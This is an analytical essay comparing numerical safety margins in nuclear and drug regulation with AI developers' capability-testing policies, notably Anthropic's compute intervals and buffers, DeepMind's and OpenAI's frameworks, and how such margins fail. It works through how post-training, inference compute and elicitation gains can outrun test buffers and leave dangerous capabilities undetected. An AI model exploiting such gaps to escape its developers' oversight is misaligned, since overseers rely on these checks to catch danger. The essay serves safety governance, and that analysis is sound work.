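The Lewis review called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) method sound, but afterward the NRC no longer considered the total risk it had calculated reliable. Over the next twenty years, the NRC developed rules for using calculated risks without basing a decision on them alone. The FDA has a similar problem with new medicines, because it must weigh benefits against harms that it knows only roughly. It chose to write out its reasons without calculating a total.

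### The 1986 safety goals

In August 1986 the NRC published safety goals for nuclear plants that included two numerical objectives. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. For people in the surrounding area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

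An American's yearly risk of death was then about 5 in 10,000 from accidents and 2 in 1,000 from cancer, so the objectives were:

0.001 × 0.0005 = 5 in 10 million per year (prompt death)

0.001 × 0.002 = 2 in a million per year (cancer)

The 0.1 percent was a convention, and many in the industry had asked for 1 percent. The objectives also cover only deaths from radiation. The Fukushima accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, a harm that neither objective includes.

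To compare a plant with these objectives, analysts would have to model the weather and the exposed population for each accident, so the NRC uses two simpler limits. Core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a "large early release" less than once in 100,000. A large early release is a rapid escape of radioactive material before emergency workers can protect the people nearby. A plant at the core damage limit still meets the cancer objective if an accident gives the average neighbour less than a 2 percent chance of a fatal cancer.

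The 1986 statement also proposed a limit of one in a million for any "large release", early or late. The staff could not find a workable definition of "large", and the commission dropped the effort in 1993.

The NRC uses its safety goals to help decide whether a new requirement for existing plants would reduce risk enough to be worth imposing. The goals are not a regulation, so a plant whose risk exceeds them breaks no rule.

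### Five plants, with the experts' disagreement left in

In 1990 the NRC published *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150). It covered five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom, the two that Rasmussen's team had analysed in 1975.

The analysts assembled panels of experts for questions that data could not settle, such as whether a containment building would survive a meltdown. The experts studied the evidence, and each assigned probabilities to a range of possible answers. The analysts averaged these probabilities, weighting each expert equally, then drew many sets of values from the results and ran each set through the whole model. Disagreement between experts therefore widened the range of final results. But in the 1975 control-rod calculation, the team had replaced a millionfold range with its midpoint.

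The table gives the estimated core damage frequencies from faults inside the plant, per million reactor-years.

| Plant | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | 6.8 | 23 | 40 | 130 |
| Peach Bottom | 0.35 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 13 |

Surry's 1990 band spans a factor of 19, which is narrower than the 1975 band, whose factor of 25 Lewis and colleagues had called too narrow. But Surry's band covers only one class of accident at one plant, while the 1975 band was supposed to cover every cause of accidents at 100 reactors.

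Earthquakes added much more uncertainty. Two groups had estimated how often strong earthquakes would strike, and the analysts reported results for both instead of choosing one. At Peach Bottom, the mean core damage frequency from earthquakes was 77 per million using one group's estimates and 3 per million using the other's. Fires added about 20 per million, over four times as much as faults inside the plant. The 1975 study had treated earthquakes and fires as negligible.

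The method could not correct for mistakes that all the experts shared, and its results depended on who was on the panels. After critics objected to how the team had chosen and questioned experts for a 1987 draft, the team repeated that work.

### "Risk-informed" and "risk-based"

A risk-based decision depends on the calculated figure alone, while a risk-informed decision also takes engineering rules and judgement into account. A risk-based regulator might let a company leave out the containment building if its calculations showed that meltdowns were rare enough. A risk-informed regulator would refuse, because the building also protects people if the calculations are wrong.

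The NRC adopted the risk-informed approach in a 1995 policy statement. The agency told its staff to use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) alongside the existing engineering rules in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. The commission wanted realistic estimates instead of deliberately pessimistic ones, and public access to the supporting data. It also expected PRA to reveal rules that were stricter than necessary, and to support new requirements where the existing ones were too weak.

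The main engineering principle the NRC kept was defence in depth, which means using successive layers of protection in case one fails. The NRC counts four layers: a robust design that avoids disturbances, systems that prevent core damage, a containment building, and emergency plans for people nearby. The layers are partly meant for failures that nobody has foreseen. Wortman and Kee also support using layers against such failures, arguing that an undiscovered failure mode has no calculable probability. Even someone who rejects that argument can want the layers, because roughly estimating the probability of an unknown failure does not prevent it.

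### One decision under Regulatory Guide 1.174

The NRC turned the policy into a procedure in 1998 with Regulatory Guide 1.174. The current version is *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). It applies when a company wants to change the conditions of a plant's licence. The change should obey existing regulations (unless the company is asking for an exemption), preserve defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins and raise risk only slightly. The company should also monitor the results.

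Suppose a plant has two emergency diesel generators. Its licence lets it run for three days while one is under repair, and the owner wants fourteen. The owner calculates a core damage frequency of 40 per million reactor-years with both generators available, and 200 per million with one out of service. It expects ten extra days of repairs a year:

(0.00020 − 0.00004) × 10 ÷ 365 = 0.0000044 per reactor-year

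The rise is 4.4 per million. The guide sorts such results into three bands.

| Calculated rise in core damage frequency | Total core damage frequency | NRC's usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 per million | No calculation needed, unless there are signs that it is well above 100 per million | Considers the change |
| 1 to 10 per million | Must be below 100 per million | Considers the change |
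| Above 10 per million | Any | Does not normally consider it |

The new total is about 44 per million, so the change passes. The limits for large early releases are ten times lower. If a tenth of the accidents led to such a release, the rise would be 0.44 per million and the total 4.4 per million, so the change would pass those limits too.

The owner still has to show that the change preserves defence in depth. The NRC lists seven considerations, including backup equipment, common-cause failures, human error and too much reliance on procedures instead of built-in equipment. Suppose the owner offers to keep a portable generator on site during repairs, but it would draw fuel from the same tank as the remaining diesel, so one contaminated delivery could disable both. A reviewer who notices this could insist on a separate tank, even if the calculated rise was only 4.4 per million.

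Engineering margin is a separate test. After a large pipe breaks, the remaining diesel generator must power enough pumps to keep the metal around the fuel below its limit of 1,204°C. If the owner's best estimate is 1,190°C but that estimate could be 30°C too low, the margin is too small. The owner can't make up for that by showing that large pipes rarely break.

After approval, the owner would monitor how long repairs take. If they took 30 extra days a year instead of 10, the rise would be about 13 per million, which is in the band that the NRC would not normally consider.

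The NRC calls the lines between the bands "intentionally blurry". Its staff can accept a result slightly over a line if, for example, the change has benefits that the model leaves out. They also track cumulative effects, since thirty changes that each added 0.9 per million would together add 27 per million. The commission decided against allowing larger increases in risk because the estimates were uncertain and plants were still discovering new safety problems.

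### A mean or an upper percentile

The calculated frequency is a range of possible values, and the NRC compares the mean with the limit. The FDA's diabetes rule instead used the upper end of a confidence interval, so a company had to be fairly sure that its drug was within the limit.

The table shows how much the choice matters for four hypothetical plants. Each has a median core damage frequency of 10 per million, and the uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. The limit is 100 per million.

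| 95th percentile divided by median | Mean, per million | 95th percentile, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 30 |
| 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 30 | 85 | 300 |
| 300 | 4,100 | 3,000 |

In the third row, the plant's mean meets the limit but its 95th percentile does not. In the last row, the mean is the stricter test because a small chance of an extremely high frequency pulls it up. For curves of this shape, the 95th percentile is never more than about 3.9 times the mean. A plant with a mean below one in 10,000 has a 95th percentile below about one in 2,600, so the choice between the two tests matters less than one might expect.

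Means are also easier to combine than percentiles. Analysts can add the mean frequencies of fires, floods and earthquakes to get the mean for the total. Adding the 95th percentiles would usually overstate the 95th percentile of the total, because it assumes that all three frequencies are near the top of their estimated ranges at once.

But neither value accounts for uncertainties that the analysts left out of the model. The NRC therefore asks companies to repeat the calculation with other reasonable assumptions and check that the result generally stays in the same band. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an accident at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee was estimated in the first calculations to be about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah, a plant in the same state with the same design and owner. Later recalculations reduced the difference to a factor of two. A change of that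 size can easily move a plant across a limit, whichever value the regulator uses.

### Medicines: written reasons or a weighted score

The FDA approves a drug if its benefits outweigh its risks for the intended patients. In 2012 Congress told the agency to use a structured framework for this judgement, and the FDA published its plan the following year. Reviewers fill in a table with rows for the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how doctors could manage them. They describe the evidence and its uncertainties in one column, and give their conclusions and reasons in another. They then write a summary explaining how the entries led to the decision.

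The table can contain many numbers, such as how many strokes the drug prevents. But the FDA decided not to combine them into a single weighted score, because it was concerned that a score would hide the expert judgement behind the weights.

Between 2009 and 2012, the European Medicines Agency worked with decision analysts and national regulators to test multi-criteria decision analysis, in which assessors score each of a drug's effects on a common scale, usually from 0 to 100. They weight each effect by how much the difference between its worst and best results matters, then add up the weighted scores. The project favoured a simple table of effects for most drugs and a full numerical model for difficult cases. European assessors now use the table routinely, but a committee still makes the final judgement.

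A simplified example shows what each side is worried about. Suppose a drug for multiple sclerosis prevents 50 relapses in every 1,000 patients and causes two serious brain infections. If one infection is as bad as *w* relapses, the net benefit in relapses is:

50 − 2*w*

The drug is worth taking if *w* is below 25. An assessor who thinks *w* is 20 gets a score of +10, and one who thinks it is 30 gets −10. The FDA objects that someone who sees only "+10" would not know that the score depends on a contestable judgement about brain infections. But an assessor who writes only that the benefits "outweigh" the risks also assumes some value of *w*, and nobody can check it.

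Publishing the break-even value of 25 would answer much of both objections. Doctors and patients could then decide whether their own value was above or below it. A break-even value is less useful for a drug with ten effects, because many combinations of weights would break even. It also doesn't help if the trials were too small to show whether the drug causes two infections per 1,000 patients or ten.

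### Targets, and rules with no stopping point

One objection to numerical goals is that they become targets. The owner of a plant with a calculated core damage frequency of 95 per million might spend money refining the calculation when a better pump would do more for safety. Once the figure is well below 100, the owner has less reason to look for cheap improvements. The NRC tries to prevent this by telling companies to use PRA to find requirements that should be stricter as well as ones that could be looser. But a company usually applies for a change to save money or time, so it has more reason to look for rules to relax.

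Engineering rules rarely define when a plant is safe enough, so they often don't settle whether it can stop at three generators or needs a fourth. The commission had its staff make the guidance on defence in depth more precise, so the 2018 guide explains its seven considerations in detail. Reviewers still have to decide what counts as a "reasonable balance" between layers, or as relying too much on procedures, and careful reviewers could disagree.

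A calculation can show that a fourth generator would hardly reduce the risk. But if the model leaves out a flood that would disable all four, the calculation will also omit the benefit of putting one on higher ground. So the rules and the calculation can each expose some of the other's mistakes, if different people check them or the same people check them separately.

### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

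In May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. In March 2026 the commission published a new risk-informed framework for commercial reactors of any type (NRC, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors; Correction*). Congress had asked for it in 2019. On July 1 the commission proposed a much broader rule, more than 550 pages long. Officials said the proposed rule could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026).

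The proposal would change how PRA affects decisions at existing plants. Companies can already make some changes without prior NRC approval if the changes do not cause a "more than minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that companies could use calculated core damage and release frequencies to show this, together with defence in depth and safety margins. They could also adopt some new methods of analysis without prior approval if the NRC had approved their programme for checking such methods.

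The NRC says that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) would supplement the engineering rules and not "replace or supplant" them. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, says the changes would remove "unnecessary conservatism". This is consistent with the 1995 policy and could free NRC staff to spend more time on important changes.

But NRC staff would no longer look for a shared fuel tank before the plant made these changes. The 2018 guide lets staff treat the lines between its bands as approximate because they review the whole application. Companies approving their own changes do not get the same freedom, so a result over the line does not pass. This strict limit helps stop changes with bad results, but it does not catch a faulty model that produces an acceptable result. How much the proposal weakens the checks would therefore depend largely on how often NRC inspectors examined the calculations afterwards.

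The July proposal would also define which accidents a plant's main safety systems must be designed to withstand, focusing on "credible, realistic risks" and thresholds backed by data. This would give engineers a clearer limit on which accidents to design for, but it could exclude a rare flood or earthquake because the records are too short to show that it is credible. The NRC says accidents outside the definition could still receive some regulatory attention, in proportion to their importance.

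On the same day, the NRC proposed to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", known as ALARA. According to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026), the principle has limited Americans' exposure for 50 years, and other countries have adopted it. It assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at the smallest doses. NRC officials say it has led to open-ended and subjective demands at very low doses. The proposal would keep the existing dose limits and specify when a plant must take further precautions.

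This complaint is reasonable because ALARA has no stopping point, but the rule also gives a plant a reason to make cheap improvements below the limit. If a $100 shield would cut a worker's yearly dose from 40 to 10 millisieverts, ALARA requires the plant to install it, even though both doses are below the American limit of 50. Under the new system, the plant would have to install it only if the dose was high enough to trigger one of the specified precautions.

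Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety specialists who criticized the 2025 order before these proposals came out, argue that the government is discarding established standards without well-tested replacements. They also say the order reduces the NRC's independence and that AI companies' demand for electricity is putting pressure on regulators. The last point has some support. Powering data centres was one of the stated uses when the NRC proposed faster licensing for very small reactors in April 2026 (Acharya, 2026, *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing*). This doesn't show that any particular rule is unsafe, but risk-informed regulation gives officials a lot of discretion, so it depends more than a fixed rule does on their freedom to say no.

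In September the NRC proposed a more risk-informed approach to designing for earthquakes, among other changes, and Nieh said the result "maintains strong safety margins" (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The NRC has also issued a final rule that lets applicants for commercial licences use earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Nieh said in July that the commission hoped to review a final version of the main licensing rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

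## Margins measured in training compute

The NRC's limits apply to a calculated frequency of accidents. AI developers had no such frequency, so Anthropic, the first to publish a numerical safety margin, measured it in training compute. It promised to test a model for dangerous capabilities each time the model's effective compute rose fourfold (Anthropic 2023). It also aimed to design tests that would give a warning while effective compute was still a factor of six below the level of real concern. Anthropic dropped the factor of six after thirteen months, and its current policy contains neither number.

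### How developers estimate effective compute

Developers can count the arithmetic operations in a training run, but the same number of operations produces a better model as methods improve. Effective compute, which corrects for this, is roughly how much computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the older methods.

To estimate it, a developer trains several models of different sizes by the same method and plots their performance against the compute used. One performance measure, given as an example by Anthropic, is cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text and falls fairly smoothly as compute grows. The developer can then find the point on the curve that matches a new model's loss.

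Suppose the older method gives a loss of 2.00 with 10²⁵ operations, and each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 0.10. The developer now trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and some better methods, and its loss is 1.94. On the old curve, that improvement would have taken:

(2.00 − 1.94) ÷ 0.10 = 0.6 of a tenfold step

10^0.6 ≈ 4 times the original computation

Effective compute has risen fourfold. Using twice as many operations doubled it, and better methods doubled it again.

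Small errors in the measured loss matter a lot because loss changes so slowly with compute. If the measured 1.94 could be off by 0.02 in either direction, effective compute may have risen by anywhere from 2.5 to 6.3 times, so the developer can't tell whether the model has reached the fourfold mark.

Predicting ordinary text may also be a poor guide to dangerous abilities. In its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic planned to track performance on a weighted mix of datasets related to its thresholds, such as coding and science. The result then depends on the weights. If a model improves as much on coding as it would from a ninefold increase in compute, but only 1.5-fold on science, weighting the two equally on a logarithmic scale gives a rise of about 3.7-fold. Because this is less than fourfold, the rise alone would not require a full round of tests, even though the model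 had become much better at coding. Anthropic called the choice of method an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with another measure.

### The fourfold interval and the sixfold buffer

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic based loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A model reached the third level if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks meant to reveal early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to have stronger security in place before training such a model, and stronger protections against misuse before deploying one.

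To keep that promise, Anthropic had to notice that a model was approaching the threshold before it crossed. Serious tests are slow, and a model in training keeps improving during them. Anthropic therefore set two numbers, one for how often to test and one for how early the tests should give a warning.

Let T be the effective compute at which a model would reach the threshold. With a sixfold buffer, the tests give a warning at T/6. In the worst case, a model is just below that point when the testers examine it, so they find nothing alarming. By the next scheduled test, its effective compute has grown almost fourfold:

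4 × T/6 ≈ 0.67T

T ÷ 0.67T = 1.5

The model is now well past the warning point but still a factor of 1.5 below the threshold. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue safely during the tests, but a factor of 1.5 does not leave much time for them. A training run on a fixed set of chips uses compute at a steady rate. If it reaches the test point after two months and the tests take another month, its total compute will have grown by a factor of 1.5, the whole margin, by the time the results arrive.

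If a test gave a warning before the stronger security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It would lock away any model that had already passed the threshold, and senior staff would meet to decide whether to delete it. But if the company concluded that the test had been too cautious, with a buffer larger than sixfold, it could write new tests and resume training. That option is reasonable, since a bad test should not stop a safe model, but it also resembles the way NASA relaxed its turbine-blade criteria. As a safeguard, the board had to approve the change and Anthropic had to include it in the published policy before training resumed.

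The sixfold figure was much harder to put into practice than the fourfold one. Testers see a score, so someone had to work out which score corresponds to a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold. The hypothetical developer described earlier set its threshold at 50 tasks out of 100. If each doubling of effective compute adds 10 tasks, a sixfold buffer is about 2.6 doublings, and the warning should come at 24 tasks. But if each doubling actually adds 20 tasks, a warning at 24 leaves a buffer of only 1.3 doublings, or a factor of about 2.5. A model that scored just below 24 would then trigger no warning and could reach almost 64 tasks before the next test, far beyond the threshold.

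To set the warning correctly, the developer needs to know how quickly the ability improves in a range that no model has reached. The developer can measure a trend in smaller models, but extending it to that range is the same kind of extrapolation that toxicologists made for saccharin and NASA researchers made for software bugs.

### Improvements after training

A model can also become more capable after its main training, when developers fine-tune it on new examples or give it better tools and instructions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures these improvements in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. A technique has a gain of 5 if it raises a model's score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

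Most of the surveyed techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. These results are dated because they come from much weaker models, and each applies only to the tasks on which the technique was tested. But they showed that someone with a small budget could produce an improvement as large as the buffer.

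Not every such gain uses up the margin. If the testers gave the model a web browser, their score already includes the benefit. The dangerous gains are those that the testers missed or that someone invents later. Anthropic tried to allow for both by counting a model as having reached the third level if it could get there with techniques that cost less than 1 percent as much as its training, and by repeating the tests every three months to catch new techniques.

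How much can techniques improve in three months? In 2024 Anthropic put the average gain from post-training at a factor of 3 a year, which it labelled an informal estimate. At a steady rate, that is about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. If effective compute from training also grows by almost four in that time, the total rise is:

4 × 1.3 ≈ 5.3 in three months

4 × 1.7 ≈ 6.9 in six months

A sixfold buffer is just large enough for the first case and too small for the second. If the informal estimate was roughly right, the company's three-month rule therefore mattered as much as the buffer.

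The margins can be converted into time using estimates from the same footnote. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and early 2024, training compute for leading models grew 4.2-fold a year and better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8. With the factor of 3 for post-training, effective progress was about 35-fold a year. At that pace, developers would use up a factor of six in about six months and a factor of 1.5 in about six weeks. Six weeks is a short time to build new safeguards, although a developer could stop training and wait.

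### Spending more computation on each answer

Users can also get better results by letting a model reason for longer or make more attempts, both of which require more inference compute (the computation used to run a trained model). This raises the same problem for a margin based on training compute, because a criminal may use far more inference compute on one task than the testers did.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, estimated how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training compute. The amount depended on the method and the task, but as a rough guide, a developer who cut training compute tenfold could often make up for it by using ten to a hundred times more compute per answer. The table applies both ends of that range to users who run the model with more compute per answer than the testers did.

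| Computation per answer, compared with the tests | Equivalent increase in training, if 10 times more inference replaces 10 times more training | Equivalent increase in training, if it takes 100 times more inference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 1.4 |
| 6 times | 6 | 2.4 |
| 36 times | 36 | 6 |
| 100 times | 100 | 10 |

A user can erase a sixfold buffer by spending six times as much as the testers in one case, and 36 times as much in the other. Neither amount is excessive for someone who cares about a single result, since testers have to spread their budget over hundreds of tasks. The lower rows may overstate the danger, because extra attempts eventually stop helping.

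The exchange rate varies so much between tasks partly because some answers are easier to check than others. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent

Repeated attempts turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds, if the user can quickly see which attempt worked. A user who has to pick an attempt at random still has a 2 percent chance of success. Villalobos and Atkinson found that extra inference could replace much more training where solutions were easy to check, as they are for some programming problems.

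Dangerous tasks differ in the same way. A hacker can find out in seconds whether a program breaks into a practice computer, but someone trying to make a biological weapon may need weeks of laboratory work to learn whether one set of instructions was right. And if a model lacks a fact it needs and can't look it up, a thousand attempts may all fail. A single sixfold buffer for every kind of threat could therefore be too small for hacking and larger than necessary for biology.

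Post-training and inference gains can also combine. If better techniques are worth a factor of 1.5 and larger inference budgets a factor of 2, the combined gain is a factor of 3. With factors of 3 and 5, it is 15. The table shows how much of a sixfold buffer would remain. A figure below 1 means the model has passed the threshold.

| Combined gain after the test | Margin left if training has stopped | Margin left if training also grows fourfold |
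|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 times | 4 | 1 |
| 3 times | 2 | 0.5 |
| 15 times | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The buffer covers a gain of 3 if the model is finished, but not if training continues between tests. It does not cover a gain of 15 in either case.

Multiplying the gains assumes that they are independent, like the failures of the two pumps, but they may not be. A model that reasons at length may get little extra help from better instructions, which would make the combined gain smaller. Or it may be able to use its tools well only when it has time to reason, which would make the gain larger. Applying an old exchange rate to new models also requires something like the constancy assumption in drug trials. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives good reason to doubt that assumption, stating that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous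 paradigm". Rates from 2023 are therefore useful for showing how a margin can fail, but a developer would need fresh measurements for each kind of threat to set one today.

### Anthropic drops the buffer, then the interval

Anthropic removed its sixfold buffer in October 2024. It explained in the list of changes that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict "the precise buffer we should require", an unusually direct admission that its own number had been falsely precise. It still described such predictions as a goal.

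The company kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the time interval from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time for thorough tests and better methods. It also dropped the 1 percent rule for elicitation and instead asked testers to match a realistic attacker's effort.

Under the old policy, a model was acceptable until a preset test triggered a warning. The revision required Anthropic to make the case that the model was far enough below each threshold, and to treat the model as having crossed the threshold if it couldn't. This is arguably stricter than a numerical trigger, since weak evidence counts against the developer. Staff also had to informally forecast how much test results would improve before the next round, and the official in charge of the policy could limit a model that was only just below a threshold to less than fourfold growth.

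But "far enough" still implies a number. If the next full test may not come until training compute has grown fourfold, a model has to be at least a factor of four below the threshold to be safe until then. By Anthropic's estimate, six months of post-training gains would raise that factor to about seven. Anthropic no longer had to write the figure down, but anyone who judged a model far enough from the threshold was relying on something like it.

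Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, kept the fourfold interval and the six-month limit. The company activated its third-level safeguards the same month. In February 2026, it rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) reported that preset capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company often could not say whether they had passed it.

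Biology was its main example. Claude models had begun to pass most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models became available before such studies could finish.

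A developer that can't tell whether a model has reached the threshold also can't tell whether the model is a factor of six below it. This is a more serious problem for a margin than uncertainty about its size. The slow trials make it worse, because at the average pace of progress before 2024, a six-month study would last as long as the old buffer.

The thresholds were useful even though nobody could locate them exactly. Anthropic credited its policy with pushing its staff to develop better filters for dangerous requests, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. When it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards anyway. The ambiguity was a bigger problem outside the company, because a developer that is unsure about its own model can't easily persuade governments or competitors to act.

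The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has no compute interval and no buffer. The company now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes an analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The main number left in the policy's thresholds is a doubling of the rate of progress, in the threshold for AI-accelerated research.

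### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the European Union

The other two leading American developers took a similar approach. In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test its models every time effective compute rose sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It also promised warning tests with an "adequate" safety buffer. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, reported that this buffer was also to be at least sixfold.

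If the buffer was exactly sixfold, it left no margin in the worst case. A model just below the warning point could grow sixfold and reach the threshold as the next test began, and any gain from better tools in the meantime would put it over. The words "at least" allow a larger buffer, so the minimum is flawed, but the buffer used in practice may not have been.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had the shortest interval between tests. OpenAI planned to test a model before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. It gave no figure for a buffer. OpenAI dropped the compute trigger in the 2025 version and did not mention this in its list of twelve main changes, though it did explain that it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up.

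| Developer | First policy | Current approach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests every 4 times effective compute and every three months, with a sixfold buffer | Risk reports every three to six months, and extra reports on significantly more capable or riskier models |
| Google DeepMind | Tests every 6 times effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, with an "adequate" buffer | Tests before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and again after large enough gains, with a buffer of unstated size |
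| OpenAI | Tests at every doubling of effective compute | Tests before releasing frontier models and after some major changes, with "appropriate" margins |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Anthropic's buffer had the same purpose, but DeepMind does not give a number for its own. If progress becomes too fast for DeepMind's buffer, the laboratory may test more often or move the alert. It also tries to give models suitable tools and enough inference compute during tests, which addresses a weakness of the old compute margins. If a model sets off an alert but seems far from the dangerous level, the laboratory may move the alert closer to that level. A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new version an improvement but criticised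 its continued reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Union published in 2025 to help developers comply with its AI Act, asks companies that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. It does not fix the margin's size, but the margin has to suit the risk and should allow for weak elicitation, improvements after the assessment and safeguards that fail. These allowances are sensible, and they match the ways a compute margin gets used up. But two companies could meet the duty with very different margins, and a regulator would have to judge each company's reasons.

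OpenAI responds to this duty with a margin that has no number. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet the European code and a Californian law. OpenAI says it applies "appropriate safety margins", and gives the example of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule this out. It also treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

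OpenAI used this kind of margin in August, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of tests and expert advice, the company could not rule out that an upcoming model called Astra had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI had only to admit that its evidence was not good enough to exclude this possibility, rather than show that the model was within some multiple of the threshold.

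This kind of margin adjusts to the quality of the evidence, as the benchmark dose does for food additives. Its weakness is that "can't rule out" has no agreed standard of proof. One expert might rule out a capability at 90 percent confidence, while another might require 99.9 percent. A company under commercial pressure could switch between these standards without changing its written policy.

### Did removing the numbers remove accountability?

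The numbers had advantages. The fourfold interval gave staff a testing schedule, and missing a test would have clearly breached the policy. The two figures together also let anyone calculate how far a model could overshoot, which is impossible when a buffer is described only as "adequate". For example, a reader can work out that a sixfold interval with a sixfold buffer leaves no margin, or that a month of testing would use up Anthropic's factor of 1.5 in some training runs.

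However, the sixfold figure implied that Anthropic knew where the danger began, how quickly a model would approach it, and how much later improvements would add. It knew none of these well, and was fairly open about this in 2023. It wrote that it only "aimed" for a factor of six, that nobody could yet establish a true upper limit on a model's abilities, and that higher levels might need a more cautious buffer or a test at every doubling. But as with the error bands of the Reactor Safety Study, readers were more likely to remember the number than the warnings.

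The case for dropping the buffer is therefore strong, but the same argument does not apply to the testing interval. A developer can test at every fourfold rise in effective compute without knowing where the threshold is, just as a reactor's owner can test a pump every month without knowing the core damage frequency. The interval was a rule about the developer's own behaviour, so an auditor with access to the training records could have checked whether the company had followed it, even though the interval was arbitrary and measuring effective compute was uncertain. Anthropic had promised a yearly outside review of whether it kept to its procedures.

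The best argument for dropping the interval is that training compute had become a worse guide to ability. A developer could follow the fourfold rule and still miss improvements that came mainly from reasoning and better tools. This is a good reason to add other triggers, such as elapsed time or a large jump on a standard test, but a weaker reason to remove the compute trigger.

Anthropic's schedule of a report every three to six months is also easy to check, but it does not speed up when progress does. At the old average of 35-fold a year, effective progress in six months is about sixfold. If progress were twice as fast, it would be 35-fold. A compute interval would bring the next test forward automatically, while the current policy relies on someone deciding that a new model is significantly more capable or more dangerous. Anthropic partly makes up for this by sharing unredacted reports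 with at least 200 employees and requiring outside review of some reports, so more people can challenge the decision than under the 2023 policy.

The 2026 rewrite also weakened Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. That commitment mattered more than either number. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead, and says it would strongly consider a pause in others. Whether or not Anthropic's argument is right, an exact margin is of little use if the developer may continue after using it up.

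A developer could bring back a numerical buffer without claiming to know more than it does. The informal forecasts in the 2024 policy would be a good place to start. Before each round of tests, staff could record the score they expect, with a range, and afterwards publish how far off they were. Suppose that over ten rounds models exceeded expectations by an average factor of 2 in effective compute, and by a factor of 8 in the worst round. A sixfold buffer would have been too small in one of the ten rounds, even before allowing for anything the testers missed. Ten rounds are not many, and the next generation of models might behave differently, but the company would have a reason for its number and a way to find out that it was wrong. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety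 policies. If several kept such records, the evidence would build up much faster than it did for reactor meltdowns.

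## The factor-of-two threshold for AI-accelerated research

If AI helps build better AI, a company's models could improve faster than its safeguards, so Anthropic set a threshold at twice the pace of progress it would otherwise expect. In August 2026, it told the public that the speed-up was less than twofold, although its private estimate was so close to two that a small change in method could have reversed the answer. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold.

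### What has to double

Anthropic included the threshold in its October 2024 policy. The effective compute of the world's most capable model would have to grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. The company put the old pace at about 35-fold a year. Because this growth compounds, doubling the pace means squaring the yearly figure:

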